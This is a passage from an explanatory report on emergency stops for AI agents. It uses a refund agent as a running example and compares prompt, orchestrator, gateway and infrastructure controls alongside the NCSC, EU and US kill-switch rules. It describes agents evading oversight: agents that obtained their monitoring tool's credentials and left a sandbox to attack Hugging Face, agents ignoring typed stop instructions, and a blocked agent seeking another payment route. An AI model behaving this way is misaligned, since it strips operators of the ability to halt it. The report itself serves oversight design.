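*Kairos* (2026) suggests moving the check lower, to the point where the host machine handles all input and output. A monitor at the tool call detects only the actions that the agent declares, while one at the host also detects requests the agent sends to Stripe from the command line. But such a request contains little about why the agent made it. Refunds for a broken kettle and an intact one look alike at that level, so a low-level check is better for enforcing a stop than for deciding when to impose one.

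### Actions that finish after the stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether a stop in the orchestrator also stops the agent's effects. The tests covered six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and used small scripted programs in place of a model. Five of the six frameworks can pause a run for human approval before an action, and all five let another action through during the pause.

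The leak arises when an agent does two things in parallel. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval to send a customer a legal letter and, in the same step, issues a refund. The framework holds the letter but not the refund, so the money has already gone by the time the operator rejects the whole step. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in every run where the model produced parallel actions of this kind. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the leak did not appear. Khan also found tool calls that took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

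Khan's repair is an external gate, SoundGate, which has to admit each action before it takes effect. Once an operator cancels a run, the gate refuses anything the run submits later, even from a tool that the framework failed to stop. In tests, it blocked every violation and added about a millisecond per change. However, it can't recall an action that it admitted just before the cancellation, and its guarantee holds only if every action passes through it. Khan uses rules in the operating system's kernel to route network traffic through the gate, but doesn't claim to contain a malicious tool that works through shared files. The mathematical proofs cover a model of the gate's core. To check that the real code matches the model, Khan ran both on 12 million operations and found no differences.

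A control is also less separate than it looks if the agent can use its administrator account. Suppose one cloud account can edit the gateway's stop list, change the number of pods and expire the Stripe key. An agent that finds the password to that account, as OpenAI's agents found the credentials for their monitoring tool, can undo every stop at once, even if the controls run on separate machines.

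### The layers side by side

| | Prompt | Orchestrator | Tool gateway | Infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence on the model | Total | None, if software handles the signal | None | None |
| Reach | Any action, if the model complies | Model calls and the tools that the loop runs | Calls that pass through it | Whatever needs the process, key or connection, but not jobs already handed to other programs |
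| Delay | Until the next model call, or longer in a queue | Until the next check, plus the age of any cached flag | Until the next call | Seconds for a process, up to an hour or so for some tokens |
| Precision | Any condition that words can express | One run, session or tool | One agent, tool, user or amount | One agent, if it has its own account, key and container |
| Collateral damage | Little | Unfinished tasks | Refused calls, including other agents' if they share an identity | Healthy systems, half-finished records, lost evidence |
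| When it breaks | The agent carries on | Often keeps the last flag value, so a running agent carries on | Depends on the settings, but refuses if it holds the only key | A killed agent may restart, while an expired key stays expired |

A prompt instruction can cover routes that a gateway rule misses, because the rule covers only the tools that someone listed. "Give no customer any money, by any route" covers store credit, the help-desk software and a browser logged in to Stripe, including routes that the shop's engineers forgot. The instruction may fail, though. In the KILLBENCH tests, the share of agents that halted for the same text ranged from about 1% to 98%, depending on the model and the set-up. But the prompt and the gateway can fail in different places, so the two together cover more than either does alone.

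### Three stops and one login

Adding layers helps only to the extent that they don't fail together. As a hypothetical example, suppose a typed stop fails 10% of the time, a stop flag 5% and a gateway rule 2%. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01% of emergencies (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001).

Now suppose the operator signs in to the chat, the flag service and the gateway's console through the same login system, and there is a 1% chance that this system is down when she needs it. The chance that no stop works becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%. The shared login has made a total failure a hundred times more likely, and improving the individual stops barely helps:

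| Change | Chance that every stop fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.01% |
| Halve the failure rate of all three stops | 1.00% |
| Add a fourth stop that fails 1% of the time but uses the same login | 1.00% |
| Add a fourth stop that fails 10% of the time but doesn't need that login | 0.10% |

A mediocre stop with a separate login is far more useful here than an excellent one behind the same login. For the shop, it could be a separate account on Stripe's website that lets the operator expire the agent's key, with the password kept in a safe. Failing closed wouldn't help, because the gateway is working normally and keeps allowing refunds.

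All four stops need a person to notice the trouble. If there is a 5% chance that nobody does in time, the total chance of failure is at least 5%, however many switches the shop has. Only an automatic limit can lower that figure, such as a gateway rule that refuses all refunds after the first $1,000 in a day. Its failure would be largely independent of both the login and the operator.

### Gentlest first or surest first

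An operator with all four layers can start with a typed instruction and escalate to an abort, then a gateway block, and finally killing the process and revoking its credentials. Or she can kill the process and revoke the credentials first, and investigate afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same choice for an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to contain sensitive data, but withdrawing access at once may severely disrupt the work.

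A rough calculation shows when each order is cheaper. Suppose a hard stop costs C in staff time, because somebody has to reconcile half-finished refunds. A typed stop costs nothing if it works. If it fails, with probability p, the operator loses an amount L while she waits to find out, and then pays for the hard stop as well. Starting gently costs p × (L + C) on average, and starting with the hard stop costs C. The gentle start is cheaper when

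L < C × (1 − p) / p

With C = $50 and p = 10%, the limit is $450. If the agent wrongly sends one $40 refund a minute and the operator waits a minute, she risks $40 and should type first. If it sends one every 4 seconds, the same wait risks $600, so she should cut first. A more reliable gentle stop raises the limit, to $2,450 at a failure rate of 2%.

The calculation assumes that L is an amount of money the shop could bear to lose. Some losses can't be expressed that way, so it also matters whether an action is reversible. Tallam sorts actions in advance into those a system can compensate for, those it can partly compensate for and those it can't, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. *Kairos* similarly distinguishes changes to stored data, which software can stage and later discard, from messages to outside parties, which are irreversible once sent. The refund agent's draft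 replies are fully reversible, and a refund is partly reversible, since the shop can ask the customer to pay again. An email that sends one customer's address to another can't be undone, so even a 1% chance that a typed stop fails may be too high.

The choice of layer also depends on the number of agents. A typed stop suits one faulty agent because the other agents keep working. With 200 faulty agents, an operator who needs 10 seconds per message would take over half an hour to send them all, and at a 10% failure rate about 20 agents would ignore the message. A single gateway rule applies to every agent's next call. It also stops any healthy agents that share the tool, which is reasonable when the fault is in a model or configuration that they all use.

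For the refund agent, the choice might go like this:

- The agent writes long-winded replies but its refunds are correct. The operator types an instruction, and aborts the run if the next few replies are no better.
- The agent refunds intact kettles every 4 seconds. The operator first blocks create_refund and the store-credit tool at the gateway. She then types "list the customers you haven't answered, then stop" and sets the Deployment to zero pods after two minutes, whether or not the agent has finished.
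- Stripe's records show refunds that the gateway never logged, so the agent or somebody else has another route. The operator expires every Stripe key the agent could have reached, sets the Deployment to zero and blocks the network before trying to find out what happened.

In the second case, the operator uses a sure stop for the harmful action and a gentle stop with a deadline for everything else. The sure stop limits the loss at once, so she can wait for the list.

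Some stops interfere with others. Once the process is killed, no agent is running to read a typed instruction. Cutting the network before turning on the stop flag can keep the flag from reaching the orchestrator, and if the process later reconnects, it may use the flag's old value until the next update. Expiring the shop's only Stripe key also stops staff from tracing refunds through the API, so they need a separate key.

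Restarting the agent requires the same care. If someone turns it back on while create_refund is still blocked, it may again respond to the refusals by looking for another way to pay. The shop can avoid this by removing the refund tools from the agent's configuration before the restart. It can then let the agent answer order queries for a day and restore refunds last, with a low daily limit.

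## What official guidance, law and surveys ask for

The shop with the refund agent can choose its own stops, because the shutdown rules that legislators have written or proposed would almost certainly not cover it. Those rules apply mainly to companies that build the largest models and to high-risk systems, such as AI used in courts or schools. Cybersecurity agencies give the most specific official advice on where a stop should act, but following it is voluntary.

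### The NCSC's advice to "pull the plug"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took actions nobody had authorised. The advice is mainly for organisations that deploy agents with a lot of autonomy. The NCSC says these organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately.

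According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, and asks for controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt the agent's communication with the model infrastructure. Both controls act at the infrastructure layer. If the shop followed this advice, its operator would kill the refund agent's process, block the agent's access to Stripe and cut its connection to the model. A copy that restarted automatically couldn't call the model, but refunds already in a payment queue would still go out.

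The NCSC says instructions should specify when an agent must stop and ask for approval. It also suggests repeating critical instructions in case compaction drops them, which is close to the remedy that worked in Chen's tests, but warns, "do not rely on prompting alone." Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. By that standard, a stop command that comes with the framework needs a backup.

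Some other recommendations would help people use a stop in time. The NCSC wants a named person or group to be responsible for each agent's activity, and suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. In July, Hugging Face fought off an attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. If the traffic had been identifiable, its staff might have known whom to call, although agents that escape a sandbox may not use the labelled connection.

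The NCSC is working on formal guidance that will replace this advice.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Three months earlier, the NCSC and five agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had published broader guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It places controls at several layers:

- People should be able to interrupt an agent while it is carrying out a task.
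- A central program should check an agent's identity and permission on every request.
- Organisations should keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.
- Software should automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

The first item requires only that a stop exists, but the next two would put one in the path of the agent's calls. If the shop removed the refund agent from its registry, the central check would refuse the agent's next refund. The agencies also warn against systems that check permissions only at startup. In their example, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool used by a customer-support agent. Because the agent relies on stored permissions, the attacker can use it to reach account functions that should need a fresh check each time. A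 cached stop flag fails in the same way, since the agent's calls can continue after the flag has changed.

The layer where the last item belongs depends on who decides that a case is uncertain. If the model decides, the stop belongs to the prompt layer, and the agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions. They also recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

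The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners direct their advice on interruption mainly to agent developers, and their advice on monitoring and privileges mainly to vendors and operators. They suggest that buyers use the list for developers when choosing a product. An organization that has already bought an agent without a working interrupt can still follow much of the advice by limiting the agent's credentials and checking its calls at a gateway.

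### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a stop button. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 doesn't specify which layer should enforce the stop. A chat message would be a weak way to meet the requirement, because the model may ignore it. A flag, a gateway block or a process kill could each qualify if the system ends up in a safe state. That condition could rule out some abrupt stops. For example, killing the refund agent after it makes a payment but before the shop records it could lead to a second refund.

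*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis, finds that the Act requires much less of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use when certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this does not clearly oblige deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. On this reading, a company could buy a system with a stop button and never connect the button to anything useful. Gardhouse and colleagues call this odd, since deployers are closest to what the system does.

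Model developers have no comparable duty under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary. The code lists loss of control as a risk but, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, doesn't discuss model-level emergency stops.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Technical standards detailing the rules were due in the last quarter of 2026 and could still define what counts as a stop. The refund agent will probably never be covered, because refunding customers isn't one of the listed high-risk uses.

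### Bills in Washington

In the United States, the most detailed proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July. It would make the Secretary of Homeland Security write rules requiring certain companies to keep the technical ability to:

1. stop a model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
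4. shut the system down.

All four act at the model service, so this is the only American proposal that specifies a layer. The third would help a business attacked by someone else's agent, because the vendor would have to be able to cut the attacker off. The business would still have to persuade the vendor or the government to act. Shutting down a vendor's service wouldn't stop copies of a model that other people run on their own machines.

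The bill covers only a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. The shop is far from meeting these criteria. A large software company that builds a frontier model into its own hosted product might meet them, so the bill doesn't completely separate developers from deployers.

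The Secretary could also order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, and the government could have answered that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, so its drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

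In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US and let the companies decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, and Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A duty limited to the largest model companies, as in the House bill, would largely avoid that problem. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

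Only one of the federal proposals, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was mainly about organisations that use agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it by 16 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to find and control agents, and guidelines on how organisations should track and monitor them.

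The prospects for all three looked poor that month. The House had one week left before a break that ran until after the November elections. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, has to start again.

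### California's order

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that asks state officials to study a kill switch for the most advanced models but doesn't require one. The officials had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, and were also to consider independent auditors inside AI companies and wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

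Newsom had rejected a similar duty in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* recounts. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the reporting requirement covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the recent hackings could go unreported.

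The recommendations create no legal duty unless the legislature passes a law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any such bill, unless Newsom calls a special session first.

| Text | Who has to act | Where the stop acts | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC interim advice | Organisations that deploy agents | Process, network and link to the model | Advice since 20 August 2026 |
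| Joint guidance | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Several layers, including a check on every request | Advice since May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not specified | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | The model service | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | Not specified in Kennedy's description | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September 2026 |
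| California's order | State officials, and perhaps developers later | Left to the study | Recommendations due 16 November 2026 |

### Whether a stop can work on a fast agent

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that traditional emergency tools suit agents. A kill switch that shuts a system down on certain triggers requires somebody to anticipate those triggers, and an agent working in new situations may cause harm that nobody anticipated. Rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken irreversible actions. Agents may also act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Article 14 assumes that halting and reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible, which Gardhouse and colleagues call naive.

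The objection is right about reversal, since no switch can recall a sent email. It is weaker on halting, because an operator can kill a process or expire a key without having predicted what the agent would do. The operator still has to notice the problem, as OpenAI's slow response in July showed, so when a person controls the switch, the difficulty shifts from defining triggers to detecting problems.

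Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the companies responsible for oversight may not get enough information from model developers to understand a model's behaviour, which matters for deciding when to use the kill switch. A gateway, however, can refuse a refund even if no one understands why the model requested it.

The first of two replies in the joint guidance is automatic detection of unusual behaviour, with software that can pause an agent or cut its permissions. This partly answers the point about triggers, because the software compares an agent with its normal pattern and doesn't need a list of every possible harm. But it may miss a wrong refund that looks just like a right one.

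The second reply is to require a person's approval before an action with a high impact or one that is hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This deals with irreversible harm much better than a switch does, because the action waits until somebody has looked at it. (The guidance also recommends rollback, but to an earlier version of the agent, which doesn't undo what the agent has done.)

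Approval takes time, which Gardhouse and colleagues count as part of the problem because close oversight can remove the reason for using an agent. If the refund agent proposes one refund every 4 seconds and an employee needs 20 seconds to check each, an hour of the agent's work takes five hours to review. The shop would have to reserve approval for large or unusual refunds, and small wrong ones would still go through. The agencies tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and for now they recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice makes a late stop less damaging, but it excludes many of the jobs companies want agents for.

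### What a survey would have to ask

Responding to the NCSC's advice, Andrew Bolster of Black Duck, which sells software-security tools, said its research found that 84% of teams want a human in the loop before an agent's output goes near production, while 30% have a formally governed process for AI coding tools. These figures cover human review and governance, though they could easily be mistaken for evidence about kill switches. His comment, published in the trade magazine Professional Security, gave no sample size or question wording.

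The first percentage measures what teams want for agents' output, and the second measures what they do with coding tools in general, so the difference between them isn't the share of teams that lack the review they want. Black Duck also profits when customers think their controls are poor. The figures only weakly support the claim that governance lags behind what teams say they want, and they don't show how many organisations can stop a running agent, or at which layer.

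A survey on that would need to ask more than "Can you stop your agents?" Jason Lemkin might have said yes before July 2025, since he had typed an instruction to freeze and could type another. The survey should ask when the organisation last stopped an agent in a live system or a drill, what it switched off, how long the last action took to end, whether anything restarted, and who can act out of hours. The results should also separate companies that run one chatbot from those with hundreds of agents. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends, and says that someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".
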